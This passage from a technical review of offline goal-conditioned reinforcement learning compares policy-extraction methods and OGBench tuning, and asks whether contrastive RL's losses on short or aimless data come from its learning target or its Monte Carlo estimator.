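where ā is the average recorded action for that state and goal. The policy starts from the collector's average and moves in the direction in which the value rises, and it moves farther when α is small. In the corridor where 10% of actions lead toward the goal, ā is −0.8. If the slope is 0.03, the policy's action is −0.7 at α = 0.3, which still leads away from the goal. At α = 0.01, it reaches the limit of +1.

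DDPG+BC can choose an action more extreme than any in the data, whereas AWR's average always lies between recorded actions. This helps only if the value function is accurate for such actions. With a small α, DDPG+BC can also learn to choose an action whose value is overestimated.

### Which goals the policy trains on

Policy extraction also needs relabeled goals, which don't have to come from the same mix as the goals for value learning. If they come from later in the same trajectory, β(a | s, g) is exactly the policy that GCBC would learn. What the collector did after each action then affects the extracted policy, even if the value function is Q\*. If the goals are drawn at random from the whole dataset, they are independent of the recorded action, so the policy can learn which actions lead to a goal only from the values.

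By default, OGBench trains the policy on goals from the same trajectory as the state. Park and colleagues found that this usually worked better than random goals, even in Scene and Puzzle, where the agent must combine behaviors from different trajectories. This surprised them because the policy never trains on many of the state-goal pairs that occur at test time, so its success depends on how well the network generalizes. They leave open why random goals usually worked worse.

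One likely reason is that random goals teach a policy to copy actions that don't lead to them, which is the problem Yang and Pajarinen's sampling scheme addresses. In the navigate data, an action and a later state from the same trajectory often belong to the same purposeful walk. Relabeling with goals from the same trajectory therefore teaches the policy roughly the right direction even without the value function. Random goals discard that information, though aimless trajectories contain little of it.

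### What OGBench retuned

The discount factor is the only value-learning setting that varies across OGBench, and it depends on the maze and the robot, not on the type of data. The extraction settings also vary.

| Setting | AntMaze navigate | AntMaze stitch | AntMaze explore | Robot arm, play | Robot arm, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL, AWR temperature | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| HIQL, AWR temperature | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
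| GCIQL, cloning weight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| CRL, cloning weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| QRL, cloning weight | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Policy goals drawn at random | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row doesn't apply to GCBC, whose training goals always come from the same trajectory, or to HIQL's lower policy, whose goal is always a state a fixed number of steps ahead.

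For the explore data, Park and colleagues cut the cloning weights of GCIQL and CRL to about a thirtieth, so for the same slope in the value function, their policies can move about 30 times as far from the average recorded action. Both methods still scored zero in the large maze, which weakens the case that too strong a pull toward the recorded actions caused their failure. That explanation remains more plausible for QRL, whose weight fell only to a third.

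HIQL's higher temperature has a similar purpose. In the corridor, if half the recorded actions lead toward the goal and half lead away, a policy trained by AWR with exact values takes an average action of 0.15 at α = 3 and 0.46 at α = 10. The earlier comparison of GCIVL and HIQL on explore data assumed α = 3, but both methods used α = 10 on those data. At that setting, the values give a single policy a clearer signal, though it is still weak for distant goals.

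Retuning also affects how to interpret the robot-arm results. In the one-block task, GCIVL and HIQL scored 18 and 26 points higher with noisy data than with play data. Both kept the same settings across the two datasets, so the change in data alone produced those gains. GCIQL scored 31 points higher, but its cloning weight also fell from 1.0 to 0.03, so we can't tell how much of its gain came from the data.

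Tuning may also explain part of the drop in success with one block, from 99% to 6%, when the expert's actions had no noise. Park and colleagues describe only a change in the noise. If the cloning weight stayed at 0.03, the agent trained on noise-free data with a penalty suited to noisy data. A stronger penalty might have kept it closer to the expert's actions and prevented part of the drop. It probably wouldn't have prevented all of it, because GCBC, which only imitates, scores just 6% on the play data.

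### When there is no simulator to tune in

The published differences between navigate and explore, and between play and noisy, were measured after retuning. Someone who has only recordings from a real robot may have no safe way to test several cloning weights. If they reuse the navigate settings on aimless data, the result will probably be no better than OGBench's explore score and could be worse. This hardly matters for CRL in the medium and large mazes, where its score is already near zero. It could matter a great deal for GCIQL on the noisy one-block data, where it scored 99% with a weight of 0.03 and OGBench has no score for the play setting of 1.0.

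Retuning can also make methods look equally robust when they aren't. GCIVL uses the same published temperature in all the maze and robot-arm tasks, so users don't need to adjust it between them. GCIQL needs a different cloning weight for each kind of data to match its published scores, and choosing one requires knowing in advance what kind of data one has. In the tuning experiment by Töpperwien and colleagues, far fewer settings worked well for GCIQL than for CRL, which suggests the same risk.

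The retuned scores are still the better evidence of what a dataset contains. If every method had used one fixed setting, a low score might reflect only an unsuitable penalty, which a reader could mistake for a lack of useful data. But the retuned scores are too optimistic as estimates of the performance a user will get from an unfamiliar dataset.

### Separate data for the values and the policy

A few months before OGBench, *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) measured how much policy extraction matters by training the value function and the policy on different amounts of data. For example, the value function could learn from 10 million steps while the policy trained on only 100,000, or the reverse. If the score rises with the policy's data but not with the value function's, better values won't help much.

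The experiments used methods that finish learning values before policy training begins, so that several policies could be extracted from the same value function. They covered eight tasks and took 15,488 training runs. Two tasks were goal-conditioned. One was the large AntMaze, with data from D4RL's walking policy, and the other was rearranging objects with a robot arm, using only images as input.

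SfBC, tested alongside AWR and DDPG+BC, samples several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest value. It also depends on the collector, whose actions the clone imitates. If the clone takes the right action 1% of the time, 64 samples have a 47% chance of including it.

The table gives the goal-conditioned scores, averaged over all combinations of data sizes. IQL here relabels goals and approximates the optimal value, as GCIQL does.

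| Task | Value function | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-large | IQL | 51 ±2 | 58 ±2 | 58 ±1 |
| AntMaze-large | CRL | 37 ±2 | 58 ±2 | 51 ±2 |
| Robot arm, pixels | IQL | 23 ±2 | 20 ±2 | 14 ±2 |
| Robot arm, pixels | CRL | 13 ±1 | 16 ±2 | 15 ±1 |

In AntMaze, IQL leads CRL by 14 points when AWR extracts the policy, but the two are level with DDPG+BC. Learning the behavior value, as CRL does, therefore doesn't by itself explain the 14-point gap. On the arm, IQL leads with either extraction method, so extraction doesn't explain every gap between value functions.

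Park and colleagues tuned α separately for every combination of data sizes and reported the best result, so these scores also depend on being able to retune α. The values they tried for AWR included α = 0, which is plain cloning, so a bad value function could hardly lower AWR's reported score below that of cloning.

The results by data size show why AWR lagged in AntMaze. At every temperature, its score depended mainly on how much data the policy had, and a better value function added little. With DDPG+BC, the policy's data limited the score when the cloning weight α was high, while the value function's data limited it when α was low. Setting α to 1.0 worked well at every data size, even when the policy and value function each had only 100,000 steps.

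The researchers give two reasons for AWR's weakness besides its confinement to the range of recorded actions. First, at high temperatures the policy effectively learns from a small part of the dataset, because an action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². On the smallest AntMaze dataset, AWR with a temperature of 3 overfitted badly. Second, the weights are always positive, so even a bad recorded action becomes more likely if the data contain no competing action. When states almost never repeat, a large network can memorize every recorded action, and AWR becomes ordinary cloning.

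This suggests that AWR depends more on the collector's skill as data become scarcer. For continuous actions, Park and colleagues advise practitioners to always use DDPG+BC instead of AWR, whatever the value function. Their table of 16 combinations of task and value function contains one clear exception, the robot arm with IQL.

### States that the collector never visited

An extracted policy can be accurate on recorded states and still fail when it reaches new ones. To measure this, researchers compared trained policies with expert policies on six D4RL tasks and then let the agents continue learning in the environment. In many of the tasks, the policies' errors on recorded states stayed flat. Their errors on the states they visited themselves went down, and these errors were also the best predictor of performance. The researchers conclude that current methods may already choose actions about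 as well as they can where they have data. The tasks had fixed rewards, however, so this conclusion is less certain for agents that must reach many goals.

They also recorded new AntMaze datasets with different amounts of noise in the expert's actions. IQL generally did better with noisier data, although the demonstrations were worse. This supports adding noise in mazes as well as with robot arms, provided the noise widens coverage around places a good policy would visit. On small datasets, AWR again failed to make full use of the value function, while DDPG+BC kept improving as the value function improved. Extracting the policy with AWR may therefore limit the benefit of collecting noisier data.

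Another experiment changed the policy's input while keeping the data and values the same. The researchers trained GCBC in AntMaze after replacing the robot's x and y coordinates with 64 numbers that contain the same information in a smoother, more localized form. The policy's errors on recorded data hardly changed, but it made smaller errors on the states it reached at test time, which raised its success rate substantially. Part of GCBC's apparent sensitivity to poor coverage can therefore depend on how its input describes a location.

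It is also possible to improve the policy while it is running. One of the researchers' methods shifts each action slightly in the direction in which Q rises:

a ← a + η · (slope of Q at a).

The method needs no new data or training, and it improved scores on many of the eight tasks tested. But it adds another setting to tune, the step size η, which ranged from 0.0003 in a simulated kitchen to 1 on exploratory data.

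### Conflicting results on exploratory data

The advice against AWR looks strongest on two tasks from ExORL, the collection of exploratory datasets. On data from novelty-seeking agents, a simulated walker that had to run scored 99 with AWR and 191 with DDPG+BC when both used IQL's values. With values from SARSA, a TD method that estimates the behavior value, the scores were 94 and 193. Switching from AWR to DDPG+BC roughly doubled the score in both cases, while switching from IQL to SARSA made almost no difference.

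Results on OGBench's explore mazes suggest the opposite. GCIVL and HIQL, which imitate selected actions, do better there than the three methods that use DDPG+BC or a version of it. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. The walker's reward depends on its speed at every step, so a small change in an action quickly affects the value. In a large maze, the same change barely affects the chance of reaching a goal hundreds of steps away, so DDPG+BC has only a small gradient to follow. If errors in the value function are larger than that gradient, they determine the policy when the cloning weight is low.

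OGBench can't test this explanation, because each baseline has only one extraction method in the mazes. GCIVL and GCIQL differ in how they learn values as well as in how they extract policies. A better comparison would be to use AWR to train a second policy from the GCIQL values that Park and colleagues learned on explore data. Their code already includes the version of AWR this needs, which they use for Powderworld.

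### Changing only the subgoal policy

Recent hierarchical methods provide more direct evidence on extraction. HIQL uses AWR twice, once for subgoals and once for actions. Its upper policy gives a recorded subgoal w the weight

exp(α · [V(w, g) − V(s, g)]),

so errors in the values of distant goals affect which way the robot sets off. Zhang and colleagues remove those values from the choice of subgoals in their diffusion method, DSP. It learns to generate the states that recorded robots reached a fixed number of steps later, both with and without the final goal as an input. At test time, it exaggerates the difference between the two to favor subgoals that suit the goal.

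They compare the two methods on the left-or-right line from the earlier analysis of HIQL. If the lower policy steps away from its subgoal with probability e, and the upper policy picks a subgoal on the wrong side with probability u, the agent steps the wrong way with probability

e + (1 − 2e) · u.

For a goal 100 steps away, subgoals 10 steps apart and a value error of 10%, both probabilities are about 8% for HIQL, and the total is 15%. If DSP picks the wrong side only 2% of the time, its total is just under 10%. As the goal moves farther away and the subgoals stay the same distance apart, HIQL's chance of picking the wrong side approaches 50%. DSP avoids this source of error, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its generated subgoals may also get worse over longer distances or with sparser data.

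In plots of the giant AntMaze, the version of HIQL with full-state subgoals often proposes points inside walls or gets stuck, while DSP's subgoals follow the corridors. DSP far outperforms HIQL in the giant humanoid maze. Because both methods use the same kind of value function and lower-level policy, this suggests that much of HIQL's failure there comes from how it chooses subgoals.

DSP's advantage also depends on how the data were collected, but in a different way from HIQL's. If the robot walks purposefully through the corridors, the data contain useful subgoals for the generator to copy. With aimless data, the generator would learn mostly from short, undirected movements. Exaggerating the effect of the goal could then help only if those movements had some connection to the places the robot later reached.

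## Does fitting the behavior policy's value explain contrastive RL's losses?

CRL loses much of its success rate when trajectories are short or aimless. An obvious possible explanation is that it estimates Q^β, the behavior policy's value, which should be less useful for choosing actions when the policy that collected the data was not heading for goals. If so, methods that try to estimate the optimal value should lose less than CRL does. Park and colleagues explain their stitch results this way.

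But CRL also differs from the TD methods in how it estimates values. It uses a Monte Carlo estimate, learned from what followed in whole trajectories, which can fail on short or aimless trajectories even when the behavior value would rank the actions correctly. The available experiments suggest that this estimate is the main problem with short trajectories, but they don't settle whether it is also the main problem with aimless ones.

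### CRL's lead over the other baselines

If CRL's learning target causes its drop in success rate, its lead over methods that target the optimal value should shrink when trajectories get shorter. The table gives this lead in AntMaze-large, in percentage points. CRL loses 87% of its success rate between the navigate and stitch data, and the last column gives the lead it would have on the stitch data if the other method had also lost 87%.

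| CRL's lead over | Navigate | Stitch | Stitch, if both lost 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | −8 | −56 | −1 |
| QRL | +8 | −7 | +1 |
| GCIQL | +49 | +4 | +6 |
| GCIVL | +67 | −7 | +9 |
| GCBC | +59 | +8 | +8 |

CRL loses ground to every other method, as the hypothesis predicts for the first four. However, a lead measured in points shrinks whenever both scores approach zero. CRL's lead over GCIQL falls from 49 points to 4, which is close to what equal proportional losses would produce, so the drop is weak evidence that GCIQL works better on short trajectories.

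CRL's lead over GCBC fell by 51 points, compared with 45 for its lead over GCIQL. GCBC depends on the behavior value as fully as CRL does, so if the learning target explained the shrinking lead, CRL should have kept most of its lead over GCBC.

The large shift against HIQL may instead come from HIQL's two policy levels. GCIVL, which has nearly the same value function but a single policy, scores only 16% on navigate data and 18% on stitch data.

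The comparison with QRL is better evidence, because QRL has no hierarchy and starts from 75%. With short trajectories, CRL goes from 8 points ahead of QRL to 7 points behind. The contrast is clearer in PointMaze-large, where short trajectories barely affect QRL but reduce CRL's score to zero. However, QRL also builds the triangle inequality into its network, so the two methods differ in more than their targets. And although QRL aims for the shortest path, it also scores zero, like CRL, on the explore data for AntMaze-large.

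The evidence from AntMaze-medium, where scores have more room to fall, is mixed. CRL leads GCIQL by 24 points on both navigate and stitch data, but its lead over GCIVL falls from 23 points on navigate to 9 on stitch. GCIVL and GCIQL use the same expectile, so the distance between their targets and Q\* can't explain why CRL's lead shrinks against only one of them.

### Joining trajectories doesn't require the optimal value

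Suppose some recorded robot trajectories go 200 steps from A to B and end there. Others start at B, and half of these go 200 steps to C while the rest go elsewhere. An agent has to get from A to C. At γ = 0.99, the optimal value of heading toward B is 0.018. The behavior value is half that, 0.009, because a robot continuing from B as the others do would go to C half the time.

Both values are higher for walking toward B than for walking away from it, so an agent that knew the behavior value could get from A to C. CRL can't learn that value from these recordings, because no trajectory that starts at A reaches C.

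SARSA could learn it without targeting the optimal value, because it updates the estimate for each recorded step toward the estimate for the next recorded state and action. Information about C would spread back through B to A if the network treated the end of one trajectory and the start of another as the same place. CRL could therefore lose on stitch data because of its Monte Carlo estimate, even if Q^β is a good target.

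Explore data has both problems at once, because wandering lowers the behavior value of every distant goal and leaves few trajectories that reach one. To separate the two causes, an experiment has to change the estimator or the target while keeping the other fixed.

### Contrastive learning with TD updates

Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, replaced the Monte Carlo part of contrastive learning with TD updates. The network learns to pick the state g⁺ that really came later out of N candidates, by maximizing the average of

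log [exp(f(s, a, g⁺)) / Σᵢ exp(f(s, a, gᵢ))].

In the Monte Carlo version, g⁺ comes from later in the same trajectory. The TD version, called TD InfoNCE, needs only one recorded step, from s to s′. It splits the loss into two parts. In the part with weight 1 − γ, the correct answer is s′ itself. In the part with weight γ, the correct answer is a state drawn at random from the dataset, and its contribution is multiplied by

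w = exp(f(s′, a′, g⁺)) / average of exp(f(s′, a′, gᵢ)).

This weight is the network's current estimate of how much more likely g⁺ is after s′ and a′ than in the dataset overall. If the robot is three times as likely to be at the dock after s′ as at an average moment, a randomly drawn dock state gets a weight of three. The network thus learns about distant states from its own estimate one step later, even when the starting state and the distant state are in different trajectories.

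The network learns the value of whichever policy supplies the action a′. If a′ comes from the behavior policy, the ideal solution is still Q^β, as with Monte Carlo learning. For goal-reaching, Zheng and colleagues take a′ from the agent's current policy, so the learned value changes as the policy improves. Their goal-reaching agents therefore differ from CRL in both how they estimate value and which policy's value they estimate.

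One TD InfoNCE experiment changes only the estimator. A policy that chose actions uniformly at random collected data in a gridworld with 125 states, and each method had to predict where that policy would go. TD InfoNCE needed about 6,500 recorded steps to match the accuracy that the Monte Carlo version reached with 10 million. Both methods had the same target, so the target can't explain the difference.

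This makes a poor Monte Carlo estimate a plausible cause of CRL's failure on aimless data, but the factor of 1,500 won't carry over to AntMaze. Trajectories in a small gridworld constantly pass through identical states, so TD updates can join them exactly. In AntMaze, joining trajectories depends on the network generalizing between similar states.

The loss function also made a large difference. C-learning, an older TD method with a binary classifier like the one in OGBench's CRL, needed about 130 times as much data as TD InfoNCE to reach a comparable error.

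### TD InfoNCE on recorded data

Zheng and colleagues also tested TD InfoNCE on D4RL's AntMaze datasets. The table puts its success rates beside those of CRL.

| Dataset | CRL | TD InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| umaze | 79.8 ±1.6 | 84.9 ±1.2 |
| umaze-diverse | 77.6 ±2.8 | 91.7 ±1.3 |
| medium-play | 72.6 ±2.9 | 86.8 ±1.7 |
| medium-diverse | 71.5 ±1.3 | 82.0 ±3.4 |
| large-play | 48.6 ±4.4 | 47.0 ±2.5 |
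| large-diverse | 54.1 ±5.5 | 55.6 ±3.6 |

The results on the two umaze datasets fit the hypothesis. When random trips replace the single repeated trip, CRL loses 2 points and TD InfoNCE gains 7. But TD InfoNCE gains nothing in the large maze, where the collector has the most chances to turn away from the goal and fitting Q^β should do the most harm.

The comparison is also less controlled than it looks. The researchers copied CRL's scores from the 2022 paper instead of training it again. Their own scores, like QRL's earlier ones, are the best from any evaluation during training, which favors TD InfoNCE if the copied scores were not selected the same way. In the reruns by Park and colleagues, CRL scored 74% and 79% in the large maze, far above the scores in both columns of the table. Implementing the Monte Carlo method carefully thus raised its large-maze scores by more than switching to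 TD raised scores on any of the six datasets.

Two gridworld demonstrations compare TD InfoNCE and CRL by training both on the same 20,000 recorded steps. In one, the collector walks in Z-shaped paths, and no trajectory connects the agent's starting point to its goal. TD InfoNCE finds a route by joining parts of different paths, but CRL doesn't find one. This agrees with the example of A, B and C, but it can't show whether the estimator or the target made the difference.

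In the other demonstration, 95% of the trajectories take a long path to the goal and 5% take a short one. TD InfoNCE learns the short path, while CRL follows the long one. Fitting the behavior value probably doesn't explain CRL's mistake, because an exact Q^β should also favor the short path. If the paths simply fork, every trajectory that took the short branch reached the goal quickly. Q^β describes what happens after a given action, so it doesn't depend on how few trajectories took that action. CRL's mistake more likely comes from having so few examples of the short branch, or from how it trained its policy.

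TD InfoNCE's results on robot-arm tasks where agents collect their own data support this emphasis on estimation. In these tasks the behavior policy improves along with the agent, so a poor fixed collector can't limit CRL. TD InfoNCE still matched or beat CRL on every task, and on the harder ones its median success rate was about twice that of the strongest baseline.

### One name for two kinds of method

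Some published results for "contrastive RL" come from methods other than one-step Monte Carlo. In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) trained robot arms from images with an off-policy version of the contrastive loss, which they credit to the C-learning paper. Their agents outperformed a goal-conditioned version of IQL on four of five simulated tasks. On two harder tasks with a real arm, their agents succeeded in six of ten attempts at each, while IQL and GCBC made no progress. Because an off-policy loss can estimate the value of a policy other than the collector's, these successes aren't evidence that Q^β is a good enough target.

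The study also does not compare the off-policy loss with the Monte Carlo one, but it does show how much success can change while the loss stays the same. On a simulated drawer task, initializing the last layer's weights very close to zero raised the success rate from 33% to 82%, and using a much larger image network lowered it from 81% to 28%. These results average only three seeds, but both effects are larger than CRL's 42-point drop from navigate to stitch data in AntMaze-medium. If a comparison of CRL with GCIQL does not control for such choices, an effect of network design can be mistaken for an effect of the learning target.

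In the same study, IQL mistakenly assigned a high value to a scene in which the gripper matched the goal image but the object was in the wrong place. A method designed to estimate the optimal value can therefore still make serious errors about which states achieve the goal.

### Supplying the missing pairs

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, describe stitching as a form of generalization, because the agent has seen the start and the goal separately but never as a pair. They argue that supervised methods therefore shouldn't be expected to stitch, however large the dataset or the network. More recordings of A to B and of B to C still don't contain an example of A to C.

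Their remedy is to add such pairs to the training data. One way is to find a place where two trajectories pass close together and pair a state on one with a goal from later in the other. In the earlier example, this would give the robot that left A a training example with C as its goal. Ghugare and colleagues report that supervised methods trained with this augmentation completed tasks whose start and goal never appeared together in the original data.

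This result weakens the hypothesis as an explanation for stitch losses. The augmented methods can join trajectories even though they still imitate recorded actions and don't estimate an optimal value. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, however, attributes the limited stitching of one supervised method, Reinformer, to its lack of a Q-value. The two explanations are compatible if a value function and added pairs are different ways of carrying information from one trajectory to another. Training OGBench's CRL with the same augmentation on stitch data would test this directly, because it would supply the missing positive examples without adding Q\*.

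Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compared Monte Carlo and TD methods in a grid where an agent carries boxes to marked positions. They trained Monte Carlo and TD versions of both C-learning and the deep Q-network (DQN). The agents collected their own data, so the study can't show what happens when a poor fixed policy collects it, but it helps separate the effect of the estimator from the effect of the target.

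In one task, agents learned to move boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and were then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. This trip resembles OGBench's stitch tasks because it joins two familiar parts at a familiar place. With one box, the TD version of DQN was nearly perfect in training and testing, while CRL and the Monte Carlo version of C-learning did much worse on the diagonal trip than in training. With four boxes, even DQN dropped to zero. An agent could move one box ahead of the others and create an arrangement it had never encountered. TD learning doesn't help with such unfamiliar states.

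Another task required agents to move three boxes after training with one box always in place. Here CRL and both versions of C-learning did almost as well in testing as in training, so Monte Carlo methods can stitch when their networks generalize well. The Monte Carlo version of DQN did poorly, probably because it explored too little.

Enlarging the value network from two layers of 256 units to a much deeper one with 1,024 units per layer narrowed the gap between training and testing for both Monte Carlo and TD methods. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that network size mattered more than the choice between the two. This is compatible with the claim that larger models won't make supervised methods stitch, because that claim is about what the methods' training objective guarantees. A network may generalize further than its objective requires, as CRL evidently does when it completes about half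 of its trips in AntMaze-medium after training on stitch data.

The researchers also tried contrastive metric distillation (CMD), a version of contrastive learning with a quasimetric distance like QRL's. CMD learned more slowly than CRL and generalized worse, probably because every trip in this grid takes the same number of steps in both directions, so there was no benefit in using a distance that can differ by direction. The test is therefore weak evidence of how CMD would perform on stitch data from a maze.

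### One improvement step on tasks with a fixed reward

Researchers have also asked whether the behavior value is good enough in ordinary offline RL. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) estimated Q^β and improved the policy once against it, while constraining it to stay near the recorded actions. On a large portion of D4RL, this beat the published results of methods that alternate between evaluating and improving the policy. It was also less sensitive to tuning than those methods, just as CRL is less sensitive than GCIQL.

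Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, reached a similar result with another method that evaluates a policy only once. They designed it as a baseline and expected methods that repeatedly improve the policy to beat it, but it was competitive on some D4RL datasets and occasionally the best.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that repeated improvement suffers from errors in estimating the value of a policy that didn't collect the data. The policy moves toward actions whose values are overestimated, and the next round of evaluation relies on those actions. The researchers also suspect that the one-step method benefited from favorable behavior policies and environments, where a single step may already reach most of the available improvement. But a single step isn't always enough, since a one-step method did much worse than a multi-step one on noisy data in Atari experiments by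 Kumar and colleagues.

The one-step method is a particularly useful comparison with IQL because both use TD learning. According to *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), both evaluate only recorded actions, but the one-step method evaluates the behavior policy, whereas IQL aims at the optimal value. Both also extract their policies with the same kind of weighted imitation. However, the original one-step method used a larger network and trained its parts in separate stages, while IQL trains its parts together.

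Among the policy-extraction experiments, the one with a simulated walker comes closest to changing only which value is fitted. Fitting the behavior policy's value did not hurt performance there, since values from SARSA worked about as well as values from IQL. But the walker earns a reward at every step, whereas maze agents have to learn from a single arrival at a goal hundreds of steps away. The behavior policy's later actions matter much more in the mazes.

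The term "one-step" can be misleading, because an agent can improve its policy in several steps while its values still describe the behavior policy. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) leaves each method's value learning unchanged and studies only how the policy improves against those values.

### The case for Monte Carlo estimates

CRL's method also has advantages, and they may explain why it beats GCIVL and GCIQL on navigate data in the ant and humanoid mazes. A Monte Carlo estimate avoids the errors that TD estimates can accumulate from step to step. If every TD update overestimates the value by a small amount ε, the total error for a goal n steps away is

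ε · (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ),

or about 95ε for a goal 300 steps away at γ = 0.99. The expectile loss in GCIVL and GCIQL may make this worse, since it favors high targets.

The error of a Monte Carlo estimate depends instead on how often the collector reached the goal. Suppose the data include 1,000 robots passing through a junction. If 10% of them continue to the goal, the estimated share is typically off by about a tenth of its true size. If only 0.1% do, the data contain about one success, and the typical error is as large as the share itself.

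We should therefore expect CRL to do well when the collector moves purposefully and badly when it wanders, even compared with a TD method that estimates the same Q^β. OGBench's results show this pattern, so we can't tell from them whether CRL's losses come from estimating the wrong value or from having too few examples to estimate it.

CRL's lead on the ant's navigate data from the teleport maze suggests that randomness in the environment also favors it over some TD methods. A TD method with a separate Q-function can also average over random outcomes, so Monte Carlo learning isn't necessary for this advantage. When Zheng and colleagues corrupted a tenth of the observations in their robot-arm tasks, TD InfoNCE kept its high success rates while QRL's fell considerably. Corrupted observations differ from teleporters, but the result suggests that the choice between TD and Monte Carlo doesn't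 by itself determine how well a method handles randomness.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A decisive test would compare agents that differ only in how they learn the value function. All would use the same network, relabeled goals and policy extraction method, and none would use a hierarchy.

| Value function | What it estimates | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo regression | Q^β | whole trajectories |
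| SARSA | Q^β | single steps |
| TD with an expectile of 0.9 | between Q^β and Q\* | single steps |
| TD with the agent's own next action | value of the learned policy | single steps |

A difference between Monte Carlo regression and SARSA would come from the estimator, and a difference between SARSA and the expectile method would come from the target. Adding CRL's own classifier as a fifth value function would show whether the contrastive loss matters. All five value functions should use the same scale. CRL's output is a logarithm, so without a shared scale, the same cloning weight would hold some policies closer to the data than others.

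The datasets should vary in how directly the robot travels to its destination, without losing coverage. Each could include the same short recordings of robots making every possible turn at every junction many times, so that no necessary movement is ever missing. The rest of the data would come from a robot that turns toward its destination with probability p and otherwise picks a turn at random. Lowering p from 1 to 0 would reduce the behavior policy's value for distant goals while leaving the optimal value unchanged. OGBench's data-collection tools make such datasets practical to record.

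Trajectory length needs a separate test, because switching from navigate to stitch also changes the robot's destinations. Each 1,000-step recording could be cut into five pieces, with the state at each cut kept in both adjacent pieces. This would shorten the trajectories while preserving every recorded step.

With five values of p, two trajectory lengths, five value functions and eight seeds, the experiment would require 400 trained agents per maze, or 2,000 if each combination used five cloning weights. PointMaze would be the best maze to start with, because a point has no legs to control and its true values are easier to calculate. The researchers could then check whether a value function ranks the turns correctly before testing whether the policy follows it. Repeating the experiment with the ant would show how much of the effect remains when the agent also has to learn to walk.

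If the Monte Carlo estimate is the cause, cutting the recordings should hurt Monte Carlo regression and CRL but leave SARSA almost unchanged. If the target is the cause, all three should fail as p falls, while the expectile method keeps working. If all five value functions rank the turns correctly but the agents still fail, the problem is in policy extraction.
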